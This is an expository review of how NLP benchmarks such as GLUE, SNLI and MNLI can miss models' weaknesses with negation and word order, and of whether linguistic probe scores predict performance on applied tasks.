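A broad benchmark can miss a model's weakness in negation or word order, partly because few of its items depend on any single phenomenon. A model can also often reach the right answer from something else in the text, such as one telling word.

### How often a phenomenon matters

Suppose a phenomenon determines the answer to 2 percent of the items in one of GLUE's nine tasks and to none in the other eight. A model that gets all of those items wrong loses 2 points on that task and about 0.2 points (2/9) on the GLUE average. If it guesses between two labels instead, it gets half the items right and loses only about 0.1 points on the average.

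Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation*, used a program to detect negation words in ordinary English and in three NLI datasets. Negation appeared in 23 to 30 percent of sentences in reviews, conversations and books, and in about 9 percent on Wikipedia. The figure was 7.2 percent for RTE and 1.2 percent for SNLI, whose premises are photograph captions and so mostly describe what is there. But MNLI had 22.6 percent, close to ordinary English, so a shortage of negation can't explain why models trained on MNLI handle it badly.

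Hossain, Kovatchev and their colleagues then read 100 pairs with negation from each dataset and asked whether removing the negation would change the correct label. The label would stay the same for 76 percent of the negations in RTE, 48 percent in SNLI and 52 percent in MNLI. For example, one SNLI premise describes a baton performer "with no shirt on". The hypothesis is that a man is doing things with a baton, which follows whether or not he is wearing a shirt.

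In *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora*, Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco (2022) did the same for the development sets of four other GLUE tasks. They also compared RoBERTa's results on negations that affect the answer with those on negations that don't. The scores below are F1 (Pearson correlation for STS-B), multiplied by 100.

| Task | Examples with negation examined | Negation affects the answer (%) | RoBERTa, when it does | RoBERTa, when it doesn't |
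|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI | 852 | 2.3 | 67 | 92 |
| QQP | 1,000 | 2.6 | 73 | 92 |
| STS-B | 225 | 4.4 | 57 | 85 |
| SST-2 | 263 | 37.0 | 86 | 95 |

In QNLI, the negation matters in only 2.3 percent of the 852 examples that contain one, or about 20 examples in a development set of more than 5,000. A model that got all 20 wrong would lose less than half a point on QNLI and about 0.04 points on the GLUE average. Scoring all the examples with negation separately would not reveal much either, since RoBERTa scored 91 on them and 93 on the rest. RoBERTa's scores on the negations that matter, 67 for QNLI and 57 for STS-B, are very rough because they are based on about 20 and 10 examples, but it did worse on such negations in all four tasks.

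SST-2, the film-review task, is an exception. Negation determines the sentiment label of about 97 of its 872 development sentences, or 11 percent. Around 80 of these contain a word like "not" or "never". The others contain a word with a negative prefix or suffix, such as "unpleasant", which a model can learn as ordinary vocabulary. A system that misread all 97 would lose 11 points on the task and 1.2 on the GLUE average, so no leading system can ignore negation here.

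Hossain, Kovatchev and their colleagues tested how models perform when negation matters more often. They took 500 pairs from each of the three NLI datasets and added "not" to the main verb of the premise, the hypothesis or both, which gave 4,500 new pairs for annotators to label. RoBERTa, trained on MNLI, scored 87.9 percent on MNLI's development set and 88.0 percent on the pairs in that set that already contained negation, but 66.7 percent on the new pairs made from MNLI. The development set did not reveal this weakness, even though MNLI contains plenty of negation.

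### Answering without the premise

If a model does well on MNLI without interpreting negation properly, it must be getting many answers right in some other way. The simplest way to check is to hide the premise and see whether the model can still answer correctly.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a basic text classifier on the hypotheses alone, using only which words and pairs of neighboring words occurred in them. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, also trained on the hypotheses alone, but used the neural network from InferSent.

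| Dataset | Most common label (%) | Gururangan and colleagues (%) | Poliak and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3 | 67.0 | 69.0 |
| MNLI, matched | 35.4 | 53.9 | 55.5 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 35.2 | 52.3 | 55.2 |

The cues come from the way people wrote the hypotheses. A crowdworker saw a premise and had to write one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Doing this quickly, many times over, encourages habits. To find them, Gururangan and colleagues measured how strongly each word goes with each label, using pointwise mutual information:

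PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

The value is zero if the word and the label are unrelated, and positive if they occur together more often than by chance. In SNLI, general words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors" were associated with entailment, because replacing "dog" with "animal" is an easy way to write something true. For neutral hypotheses, workers added unsupported details, such as a reason or an adjective like "tall" or "sad". For contradictions, they used "nobody" and "no", or wrote that somebody was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. The word "cat" was also associated with contradiction, probably because many of the photographs showed dogs.

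The instructions may have taught workers some of these habits. SNLI's guidelines paired the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" with the sample entailment "There are animals outdoors" and a sample neutral sentence in which puppies were running "to catch a stick". Sentence length was another cue. Half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least twelve tokens, counting both words and punctuation marks, were neutral. Entailed hypotheses tended to be short, since workers could produce them by deleting words from the premise.

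Models given both sentences also benefit from these cues. Gururangan and colleagues called a test example "easy" if their hypothesis-only classifier got it right and "hard" if not. DIIN, the best of the three full models they tested, scored 87.6 percent on the easy part of MNLI's matched set and 64.1 percent on the hard part. They concluded that such models rely heavily on the cues. However, a model that relied only on them would get nearly all the hard examples wrong, so DIIN must also have used the premise. It may have used the premise for little more than counting the words the two sentences share, and HANS showed how far a model can get on MNLI with that shortcut.

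Deleting the easy examples does not solve the problem. Removing every contradiction that contains "no", for example, leaves the word only in neutral and entailed examples, so it becomes a cue for those labels instead. The easy examples are also correct, and a model should learn facts such as that a dog is an animal.

The cues vary with how the data was collected. Of the ten datasets that Poliak and colleagues tested, SNLI and MNLI were the only two for which people were asked to write the hypotheses, and on these two the hypothesis-only model showed the largest relative gains over always guessing the most common label. On four of the others, it showed no gain. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) reports that such models also do poorly on its examples, which annotators wrote to fool a model.

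Tests of specific phenomena can have the same fault. One of the ten datasets recasts judgments about the participants in an event, with hypotheses such as "The judge was aware of the dismissing". The hypothesis-only model got 86.6 percent of these right. Always guessing the most common label would get 65.4 percent, and the best published system, which saw both sentences, got 80.6 percent. Some of the model's accuracy may come from knowledge of the world, since judges are usually aware of what they dismiss. Poliak and colleagues thought such knowledge might be a legitimate part of understanding language, unlike statistical accidents of a dataset. Their baseline's score doesn't separate the two, but researchers still use the baseline to look for cues, as in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026).

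### Shuffled words

Hiding the premise works only for tasks with two texts, and it removes all of one text's meaning. Shuffling a text's words keeps the words but destroys most of the grammar.

In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT (a smaller relative of BERT) on six GLUE tasks with two labels. For each model, they kept only development examples it answered correctly, balanced between the two labels, so accuracy started at 100 percent. They then shuffled the words of one sentence in each example. In a separate test, they swapped only two nouns, which leaves the sentence grammatical but often changes its meaning.

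Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, shuffled the pretraining text instead. They trained one RoBERTa model on books and Wikipedia and another on the same sentences with their words in random order, then fine-tuned both on unshuffled GLUE data. The last two columns give their results as accuracy, or Matthews correlation for CoLA.

| Task | Still correct after shuffling (%) | Still correct after a noun swap (%) | Normal pretraining | Shuffled pretraining |
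|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 50.7 | 71.8 | 52.5 | 31.1 |
| RTE | 75.7 | 85.9 | 73.6 | 68.5 |
| QQP | 83.2 | 86.9 | 91.3 | about 91 |
| MRPC | 83.9 | 96.5 | 89.1 | 86.1 |
| SST-2 | 84.0 | 97.8 | 93.8 | 90.4 |
| QNLI | 89.4 | 94.3 | 92.5 | 89.1 |
| MNLI (matched) | not tested | not tested | 86.1 | 82.6 |

On CoLA, the models rejected nearly all the shuffled sentences as ungrammatical, so they kept about 50 percent of their correct answers, because half of the original sentences were already unacceptable. On the other five tasks, they kept between 76 and 89 percent. On STS-B, which Pham and colleagues scored by correlation, the score fell only from 89.7 to 87.8.

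Pham and colleagues argue that a system with real understanding should reject a shuffled sentence or do no better than chance on it. That seems too strict for film reviews. One of their shuffled sentences is "'s thrilling film are performances the", and a reader can still tell from the word "thrilling" that the reviewer liked the film. RoBERTa apparently relied on the same kind of evidence. For each example that RoBERTa classified correctly in all five random orders, they found the word that contributed most to its answer and looked it up in a list of positive and negative words. The review was always positive when the list marked the word as positive, and was negative 94.4 percent of the time when the list marked it as negative.

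Ignoring word order is harder to excuse in QNLI, where a model judges whether a sentence answers a question. RoBERTa correctly judged that a sentence about the Apollo program answered a question about how long Phillips managed the Apollo missions. When the question became "How long did Apollo manage the Phillips missions?", the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.99. Pham and colleagues traced this to 15 of the model's 144 attention heads, the components that relate words to one another. These 15 matched similar words in the question and the candidate answer, such as "manage" and "managed", regardless of position. Switching them off cut accuracy from 100 to 75.5 percent on examples the model had got right, while switching off 15 random heads cut it to 97.0 percent.

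In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) found that 98.7 percent of MNLI examples have at least one word order, other than the original, for which a model gives the correct label. But a program that guessed at random among the three labels for each of eleven orders would get at least one right 98.8 percent of the time, so this figure is weaker evidence than the average result over random shuffles, which Pham and colleagues report.

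Pretraining on shuffled text lowered accuracy by 3.3 points on average. This is a large difference on the GLUE leaderboard but a small one for a model that had never seen a normal sentence before fine-tuning. On PAWS, a paraphrase test whose sentence pairs share most of their words and often differ in order, accuracy fell from 94.5 to 89.7 percent. The model can't have solved PAWS without using word order, so it must have learned to use it from the labeled examples. The experiment therefore shows that most GLUE tasks need little knowledge of word order from pretraining, though they may still need some that the model can learn during fine-tuning.

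A version of RoBERTa pretrained and fine-tuned without information about word positions did much worse, scoring 63.4 percent on MNLI and 57.2 percent on PAWS, though it still scored 87.8 percent on QQP. But its pretraining had hardly helped, since it did about as well on most tasks as a network with random starting weights. We therefore can't attribute the whole drop to the tasks' need for word order.

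### Deleted words

In *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?*, Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2022) deleted every word of one class, such as nouns, verbs or adjectives, instead of rearranging words. They did this to the training data, the evaluation data or both. They left out WNLI and used RoBERTa for the other eight tasks. The table gives correlations for CoLA and STS-B and accuracy for the other six.

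| Task | Intact text | Evaluated without nouns | Evaluated without verbs | Trained without nouns, evaluated on intact text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 64.1 | 17.8 | 4.3 | 39.7 |
| RTE | 70.0 | 53.8 | 65.7 | 47.3 |
| STS-B | 90.1 | 56.1 | 85.5 | 81.7 |
| QNLI | 92.6 | 71.0 | 87.4 | 89.1 |
| QQP | 91.3 | 72.6 | 86.0 | 86.7 |
| MNLI (matched) | 87.9 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 85.6 |
| SST-2 | 94.6 | 87.3 | 89.3 | 94.0 |
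| MRPC | 88.7 | 82.4 | 85.5 | 86.3 |

Talman and colleagues conclude that high performance on most GLUE tasks does not require understanding what the sentences mean. Their results for SST-2 and MRPC support this best. One SST-2 review reads "an unclassifiably awful in - and" without its nouns, but the word "awful" is enough to show that the review is negative. In MRPC, 76 percent of the sentence pairs that the model classified correctly without nouns still had a word in one sentence that paraphrased a word in the other.

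The conclusion is too strong for the other tasks. On QNLI, where guessing gives about 50 percent, removing the nouns halved the model's advantage over guessing. On STS-B, the score fell by 34 points. The MNLI result in the last column is weak evidence about whether the task requires nouns. The model trained without nouns was only about two points worse on intact sentences, but it had already learned about nouns in pretraining and had them available in the evaluation.

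RoBERTa may also have inferred some of the missing words. When all the nouns were removed from an MRPC sentence, it could still guess the first one 14.7 percent of the time, and when all the verbs were removed, it could guess the first verb 31.1 percent of the time. Filling a gap from context requires knowledge of the language, so a good score on damaged text can't be taken entirely as evidence of shallow processing.

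### Adding grammar to a model

All of these experiments take information away. If applied tasks depended heavily on grammar, giving a model more of it should raise its scores.

Kuncoro, Kong and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Structure Distillation Pretraining For Bidirectional Encoders*, tried this with BERT, which learns in pretraining by predicting hidden words. They used two "teacher" models that build a grammatical tree while they predict words, one reading from left to right and the other from right to left. For a hidden word w, they combined the teachers' predictions roughly as

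p(w | context) ∝ p_left(w | words before) × p_right(w | words after) / p(w)

where p(w) is the word's overall frequency. In "The dogs by the window ___ the cat", the words before the gap call for a plural verb, such as "bark" or "chase". The words after it rule out "bark", because one can't bark a cat. BERT then learned partly from the true word and partly from these probabilities.

The new model did better on all six structured prediction tasks, in which the output is a tree or a set of labeled phrases rather than one label. Relative to the earlier error, the reduction was 7.6 percent on parsing newspaper sentences, 3.6 percent on finding expressions that refer to the same thing, and 2.2 percent on identifying who did what to whom. For example, the score for shared reference rose from 72.7 to 73.7, which closed 3.6 percent of the 27.3-point gap to a perfect score. Teacher models of a similar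 size that did not build trees gave no such benefit.

On GLUE, the model's average fell from 80.3 to 80.0. CoLA rose from 53.1 to 55.3, but the average of the other results fell from 84.2 to 83.5, which is about 4 percent more error. Kuncoro and colleagues call this a "partial dissociation" between GLUE and tasks that depend more on syntax. They suggest that most of GLUE relies more on word meaning. They also suggest that the teachers, which were trained on only about 3 percent of BERT's training sentences, may have made the model slightly worse at capturing meaning, which could have hidden a small benefit from syntax.

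In *Is Supervised Syntactic Parsing Beneficial for Language Understanding Tasks?*, Glavaš and Vulić (2021) used a more direct method, training BERT and RoBERTa to parse English sentences before fine-tuning them on MNLI, on PAWS and on SocialIQA, a test of reasoning about social situations. RoBERTa became a good parser, linking 93 percent of words to the right grammatical head, but this training had a "very limited and inconsistent effect" on the other tasks.

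A model that already knows enough grammar would gain nothing from more grammar training, even on a task that depends on grammar. Glavaš and Vulić found that training on parsing changed the internal representations of well-pretrained models only slightly, which fits this explanation. Kuncoro and colleagues' experiment is more informative because their model still had grammar to learn. Its grammar improved measurably on other tests, but its GLUE scores did not improve, except on CoLA.

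Syntax helps more when the output is a structure. *Joint Universal Syntactic and Semantic Parsing* (2021) reports a small but consistent benefit for semantic parsing, which turns a sentence into a formal representation of its meaning. *Syntax-augmented Multilingual BERT for Cross-lingual Transfer* (2021) also found a significant gain on semantic parsing and only a marginal one on XNLI, a multilingual NLI test. It suggests a different reason for the gap, namely that semantic parsing datasets have few training examples and XNLI has many. In line with this, Kuncoro and colleagues' gains were larger when they fine-tuned on only 5 percent of the data. With enough labeled examples, a model may learn the grammar it needs from the task.

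Pham and colleagues also made RoBERTa more sensitive to word order by first training it to tell real sentences from copies with two words swapped. On their shuffling test, its sensitivity rose by a factor of about 1.5 to 2. Its average accuracy rose by one point on RTE and by less than 0.2 points on QNLI, QQP and MRPC, and fell by 0.3 points on SST-2. *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation* (2023) describes a similar change in models trained to label scrambled text as invalid. These models could learn to detect changes in word order, but ordinary training on the tasks did little to teach them this.

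### Redundancy in language and cues in datasets

One reply is that ordinary language is redundant, in that writers usually give more clues to their meaning than readers need. Pham and colleagues cite experiments in which people also ignored word order, especially when one interpretation was much more plausible than the other. Sinha and colleagues also say that earlier researchers may have overstated how much human understanding depends on word order, but they give equal space to the possibility that the tasks are flawed.

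If this is right, a task that rarely needs word order may be a fair sample of what people want done. Someone who buys a program to sort film reviews wants to know how many it will sort correctly. If most reviewers reveal their opinion in a word like "thrilling", a test in which such words are usually enough will give an accurate estimate. Filling the test with reviews that depend on subtle grammar would make the program look worse than it is.

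This argument defends a benchmark only if the cue also predicts the right label outside the dataset. "Thrilling" does, because film critics generally use it as praise. But crowdworkers writing sentences for SNLI used "nobody" as a quick way to make a sentence false. If a newspaper used an NLI model to check summaries against articles, a model that treats "nobody" as a sign of contradiction would reject accurate summaries that say "nobody was hurt." Its SNLI score would overstate its usefulness as well as its understanding.

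QNLI falls between these cases. Some word matching is natural because people search with words they expect the answer to contain. But QNLI's question writers already knew the answers, so they may have reused the passage's wording more than someone with a real question would. Hossain and colleagues point to a newer dataset of questions from people who wanted the information. Testing the same model on such questions would show how much of its word matching carries over to real use.

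How often a phenomenon occurs also depends on the application. One negation in about 80 sentences may be normal for photograph captions, but it would be far too few for radiology reports, where "no sign of a fracture" and "a sign of a fracture" call for different treatment. A hospital could learn very little from SNLI about whether a model is safe to use there, even if SNLI had no surface cues.

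## Does doing well on specific phenomena predict doing well on applied tasks?

Models that do better on tests of specific phenomena usually do better on applied tasks too, but how strong the correlation is depends a lot on the models, phenomena and tasks being compared. Scores can also correlate when the task doesn't depend on the phenomenon. For example, negation almost never affects the answer in QNLI, but a negation test could still rank models correctly for QNLI, because a better model tends to be better at many things. Most of the evidence comes from classifier probes, with less from test suites.

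### Comparisons of existing models

Perone and colleagues (2018) tested 11 sentence encoders, models like InferSent that turn each sentence into a single vector, on nine applied tasks and ten probing tasks. In *Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Sentence Embeddings*, Eger, Rücklé and Gurevych (2019) used these results to compare how the two kinds of task rank the encoders. The average Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.64. Among the probing tasks, sentence length predicted the applied-task rankings best, with an average correlation of 0.83. Word content, which tests whether a vector reveals that a sentence contains a certain word, predicted them worst, with an average of 0.04.

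It is odd that sentence length came first, since a review's length is a poor guide to whether it is favourable. Eger and colleagues suggest that the applied tasks may depend more on superficial features than on meaning. Their paper also includes evidence for a different explanation. Popular encoders produce vectors of very different sizes, from 300 numbers to more than 4,000, and simple classifiers generally do better with larger vectors. Larger vectors also have more room to record sentence length. Vector size could therefore produce much of the correlation even if no applied task used length.

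Another 2018 study, by Conneau and colleagues, compared more than 40 combinations of similar encoder designs. Word content had the strongest correlation with the applied tasks, although it was the worst predictor for the encoders in the other study.

How well a probe predicts applied performance also depends on the language. Eger, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020), in *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages*, tested seven encoders in English, Turkish, Russian and Georgian on three applied tasks: recognizing arguments, classifying sentiment and sorting questions by type. Scores on a probe for subject-verb agreement correlated positively with scores on sentiment and question sorting in every language except English. Scores on a probe for sentence length correlated positively with applied scores only in English and negatively only in Georgian. The agreement probe was the best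 predictor overall, with positive correlations in seven of the 12 combinations of language and task.

Eger and colleagues suggest that agreement is more predictive in the other three languages because it is grammatically more complex there. That is plausible, but seven encoders are too few to be confident, and the data for two of the three applied tasks outside English came from Google Translate.

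Waldis and colleagues compared how more recent models rank on *Holmes*, the large collection of classifier probes from 2024, and on OpenLLM, a leaderboard that scores models' written answers to exam questions, mathematics problems and the like. The agreement between the two rankings (Kendall's tau) was between 0.55 and 0.58 for syntax, semantics and discourse, 0.65 for word structure, and 0.78 for reasoning, a category that includes negation and speculation. Model size probably contributes to all of these figures, because larger models tend to do better on both the probes and the leaderboard.

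Waldis and colleagues also found that asking models about phenomena directly is unreliable. On the BLiMP tasks, a ranking based on probes and one based on the models' replies to written instructions had a tau of only 0.05, and most of the replies were worse than random guessing. Because of this flaw in the test, a researcher who tested grammar only through such replies might wrongly conclude that it is unrelated to applied tasks.

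### How noise and a narrow range lower a correlation

A model's score depends partly on luck, such as which questions are in the test set or the order of the training examples. The reliability of a test is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from real differences between models. Charles Spearman, who also gave his name to the rank correlation, published a formula in 1904 for how much unreliable tests weaken a correlation:

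observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Statisticians call this weakening attenuation. The formula assumes that luck affects the two tests independently.

Suppose that ability at negation and ability at question answering have a true correlation of 0.8 across a large, varied group of models. On each test, real ability has a standard deviation of 10 points, and luck adds error with a standard deviation of 5 points. Each test then has a reliability of 10² / (10² + 5²) = 0.8, so the observed correlation between scores is 0.8 × √(0.8 × 0.8) = 0.64.

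Now suppose a researcher picks only models that are similar at negation, with a standard deviation of 4 points instead of 10. The link between the two abilities and the amount of luck stay the same.

| | Varied models | Similar models |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of ability at negation | 10 | 4 |
| Standard deviation of ability at question answering | 10 | 6.8 |
| Reliability of the negation test | 0.80 | 0.39 |
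| Reliability of the question-answering test | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| True correlation within the group | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| Observed correlation | 0.64 | 0.24 |

In the second group, models differ at question answering mostly for reasons other than how well they handle negation, and luck accounts for more of the differences in their scores. A researcher who observed 0.24 might wrongly conclude that negation matters little for answering questions.

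Probe scores can be unreliable. Eger and colleagues (2020) ran English probes on the same encoders with four types of classifier and six sizes of training set. Scores from logistic regression had an average correlation of 0.79 with scores from a small neural network, but only 0.20 with scores from naive Bayes, another simple classifier. If we treat these figures as rough reliabilities, then even if a property correlated perfectly with performance on an applied task, the observed correlation could be at most √0.79, or about 0.89, using the first figure and about 0.45 using the second. A correlation near zero is therefore poor evidence that a task doesn't need a property.

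However, noise and a narrow range can't fully explain the disagreement about word content. The correlation was higher in the group of similar encoders, where one would expect a narrow range to lower it. Perhaps those encoders happened to differ a lot in how well they preserved individual words.

### Different versions of one model

Differences in size and design matter less if all the models start out the same. In *Intermediate-Task Transfer Learning with Pretrained Models for Natural Language Understanding*, Pruksachatkun, Phang and colleagues (2020) trained the large version of RoBERTa on one of 11 intermediate tasks, such as MNLI, QQP or questions about everyday situations. They then fine-tuned copies of the resulting model on ten target tasks, eight of them from SuperGLUE, and on 25 tests of narrower skills. They ran this three times for each intermediate task and three times without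 one, which gave 36 results for each of the 35 tasks and tests, or 1,260 in all. They call the 25 tests probing tasks, but they fine-tuned the whole model on each one, so the results reflect what a model can learn from examples as well as what it already represents.

Three of the tests that correlated strongly with the target tasks involve detecting swapped neighbouring words, swapped clauses or a replaced word in a sentence. CoLA also correlated with the target tasks, as did several tests of meaning, including those for whether two expressions refer to the same thing and what properties the participants in an event have. Most of the other sentence-classification tests did not correlate with them, including those for tense, sentence length and whether the subject is singular or plural. Tests of function words, such as detecting a swap of "a" and "the", were generally uncorrelated too.

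Spotting a replaced word is similar to RoBERTa's pretraining task, predicting hidden words. Pruksachatkun and colleagues suspect that some intermediate tasks made the model forget part of what it had learned in pretraining. Training on QQP first, for example, lowered the average on the target tasks by 7.1 points and the score for spotting a replaced word by 2.5. Training the model to label each word with its grammatical category lowered them by 9.9 and 3.6 points. The intermediate tasks that helped barely changed the replaced-word score. For two of the three tampering tests, the correlation came almost entirely from how badly intermediate training had damaged each model, so these tests can identify a damaged model but would help little in choosing between two good ones.

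The tests that showed no correlation may have had scores that varied too little to reveal one. Scores for estimating the depth of a sentence's grammatical tree, for example, moved by at most 1.4 points from a baseline of 76.1. Some of the target tests are also noisy. CommitmentBank, an inference task, has only 57 development examples, so one answer changes accuracy by almost two points. Some training runs also failed. After training on QQP, the average score for labelling parts of speech fell from 98.1 to 0.7, and it is hard to believe that the model lost that much grammatical knowledge. Pruksachatkun and colleagues kept the failed runs in their analysis and concluded that they could not say which specific skills helped.

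Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz (2022), in *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing*, damaged models on purpose. They took five pretrained models and made five corrupted versions of each of four of them by training them further on scrambled Wikipedia text. They probed all 12 layers of the resulting 25 models for seven properties, which gave 84 scores per model, and used linear regression to predict each model's fine-tuned results on six GLUE tasks. To judge the predictions, they compared them with predictions from random numbers:

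error reduction = (error with random numbers − error with probe scores) / error with random numbers × 100

With the best three probe scores for each task, the reduction was 42 percent for RTE, 48 for MRPC, 73 for SST-2, 76 for CoLA, 77 for QQP and 81 for QNLI. Taken at face value, this is the best evidence that a few narrow tests can predict applied results. But Zhu and colleagues found the best three by trying all of the more than 95,000 possible combinations of the 84 scores, and with only 25 models, some combinations will predict well by luck.

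They also made predictions from one property at a time, using all 12 layers without searching for the best ones. On average, this reduced the error by between 38 and 43 percent compared with using random numbers. By the standard formula for such regressions, fitting 12 random numbers to about 20 models produces around 70 percent more error than guessing the average score, so a reduction of about 42 percent would only match that guess. Some results were clearly better, such as a 79 percent reduction when the probe for singular and plural subjects predicted CoLA. For RTE, five of the seven properties gave reductions of less than 7 percent, and the subject probe predicted scores less accurately than random numbers did.

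The method could still save developers time. Probing took less than an hour on graphics processors plus 1.3 hours on ordinary ones, compared with about 30 hours on graphics processors for fine-tuning. A developer could use it to detect a faulty model quickly. It is less clear whether it can choose among uncorrupted models, because 20 of the 25 models were corrupted.

### Properties that a model encodes but doesn't need

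A probe can also predict task performance when the task doesn't use the property. In the experiment mentioned earlier, from *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested properties that never vary in the training data. In one version, they trained some sentence encoders on roughly 70,000 MultiNLI pairs with both main verbs in the past tense, and others on an ordinary sample of the same size, then probed both for tense. For one typical encoder, the probe got 82.8 percent right after training on the past-tense pairs and 82.9 percent after training on the ordinary ones, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

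Much of the information about tense came from the pretrained word vectors that the encoders started with. When Ravichander and colleagues replaced these with random vectors and trained the same type of encoder on all of MultiNLI, the accuracy of the tense probe fell from 82.5 to 61.4 percent, and the encoder's accuracy at inference fell from 70.1 to 63.3 percent. The pretrained vectors improved both results, so the encoder that encoded tense better was also better at inference. Nothing in the experiment suggests that encoding tense helped with inference.

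Even the encoders that started with random vectors encoded tense somewhat better than chance after training on the past-tense pairs. To see how this could happen, Ravichander and colleagues made an artificial inference task from strings of letters. The premise "entails" the hypothesis if both begin with the same letter, a or b. They inserted c at random into half of the strings. The c's are irrelevant to the task, yet a probe could detect them well above chance. The probe did worse on networks with smaller internal representations, although those networks did the task equally well. A network with spare capacity apparently keeps some information that the task doesn't require, so size is again a likely common cause of good probe scores and good task scores.

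### More pretraining text

In *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) varied the amount of text a model learns from, which should affect results on both kinds of test. They used 12 versions of RoBERTa, three each trained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, along with the ordinary base version, which was trained on about 30 billion. They also included three models with random weights and no pretraining.

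They measured each model in four ways. They trained classifier probes on ten labelling tasks, such as identifying parts of speech and working out who did what to whom. For the same tasks, they calculated description length, which also reflects how difficult the task is for the probe to learn. They used BLiMP to test whether the models preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. They also fine-tuned the models on five SuperGLUE tasks, including RTE, COPA and a task with yes/no questions.

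| Measure | Effect of more pretraining text |
|---|---|
| Classifier probes | 90 percent of the possible gain with under 20 million words |
| Description length | Most of the improvement with under 100 million words |
| BLiMP | Within 9 points of people at 100 million words, and 6 points better with more text |
| SuperGLUE tasks | Fastest improvement beyond 1 billion words on most tasks, and little sign of levelling off at 30 billion |

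Models learned some phenomena much sooner than others, and syntax slightly sooner than meaning. Agreement improved almost entirely between 1 million and 10 million words of training text, while questions that move a word far from its usual place, as in "Which bikes is John fixing?", took up to 100 million. Even the model trained on 30 billion words did not learn BLiMP's quantifier contrasts well.

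Over the whole range of models, both kinds of score rise with the amount of training data, so they would correlate. Above 100 million words, though, the linguistic scores are almost flat while the SuperGLUE scores climb steeply. BLiMP would therefore be a poor guide to how much better a model trained on 30 billion words does on SuperGLUE than one trained on 100 million. This counts against the claim that handling these phenomena is enough for applied tasks, but it may still be necessary. Zhang and colleagues think that encoding such features is almost certainly necessary for understanding language.

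They offer two explanations for the gap. One is that the applied tasks also require knowledge of the world, which models learn slowly from text. One of their ten probing tasks supports this. It uses Winograd sentences, which require common sense, and unlike scores on the other nine tasks, its scores rose noticeably only between 1 billion and 30 billion words of training text.

The other explanation is that models pretrained on less text already encode the grammar but don't use it, as seems to have happened with BERT on HANS. In a separate 2020 study, Warstadt and others had found that RoBERTa can extract many linguistic features after little pretraining, but needs orders of magnitude more before it generalizes from them rather than from surface features. Zhang and colleagues expected description length to show a similar delay, since it was meant to reflect how accessible a feature is, but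 it levelled off as early as ordinary probe accuracy. They point out that description length mostly tracked probe accuracy, so it may have been unable to detect a delay.

Both explanations could be right, and the experiment can't separate them, partly because the 30-billion-word model also learned from news and web pages, while the others learned only from Wikipedia and books. Its extra knowledge may come from the kinds of text as much as from the amount.

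A result from T5, another pretrained model, conflicts with the finding that applied tasks need billions of words. Versions of T5 trained on about 500 million words of text did about as well on applied tasks, including SuperGLUE, as versions trained on 34 billion. All the T5 versions trained for the same number of steps, so the ones with less text went over it many times. The small-data versions of RoBERTa, by contrast, stopped early, when they were no longer improving. Applied tasks may therefore need longer training more than new text, although the two models also differ in design. T5's result casts doubt on the need for billions of words, but it doesn't show that models learn applied skills as early as grammatical ones.

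In *Probing Across Time*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) directly studied the length of training. They repeated RoBERTa's pretraining, saved about 62 intermediate versions and probed each one. They also fine-tuned 14 of the versions on eight applied tasks. For each test, they recorded the point in pretraining when the model first reached 97 percent of its best score.

CoLA reached that level after 16 percent of the training, the linguistic probes after 20 percent, SST-2 after 32 percent and BLiMP after 36 percent. MNLI, MRPC and SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension, came later. Most tests of facts and common sense took more than half of the training. ReCoRD, another reading test, and the Winograd sentences were the last applied tasks to reach it. SQuAD and ReCoRD both ask questions about a passage, but ReCoRD was designed to depend more on common sense, so the fact that it came later supports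 the first of the two explanations.

The gap that Zhang and colleagues found is thus partly due to testing on SuperGLUE. Several GLUE tasks need much less pretraining, which fits the earlier finding that one word is often enough to classify a film review. The 97 percent threshold slightly exaggerates how little pretraining SST-2 needs, since guessing already gets about half the answers right. CoLA doesn't have this problem because guessing scores zero on it.

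### The BabyLM challenges

In BabyLM, a yearly contest held since 2023, researchers train language models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a stricter track. This is roughly the amount of text at which the linguistic scores level off. The organizers want to narrow the gap between machines and children, who learn a language from far fewer words than commercial models do. They test the models on both BLiMP and tasks from GLUE and SuperGLUE, so the results are well suited to comparing the two kinds of test.

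*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), on the first contest, plots every submission by its BLiMP and GLUE scores. The best model was only about 3 percent below people on BLiMP, and many models came close to the human level on both tests. Wilcox (2025) concludes that models can learn robust linguistic generalizations from a human-sized amount of text, though not yet in the way that people do. The models had labelled examples to learn from for GLUE, so their scores don't necessarily contradict the finding that applied tasks need far more text. When the organizers tested their baseline models on GLUE and SuperGLUE tasks without fine-tuning, the results were no better than chance. The contest also used the crowdworkers' scores as its human level for GLUE, and these are fairly easy to match.

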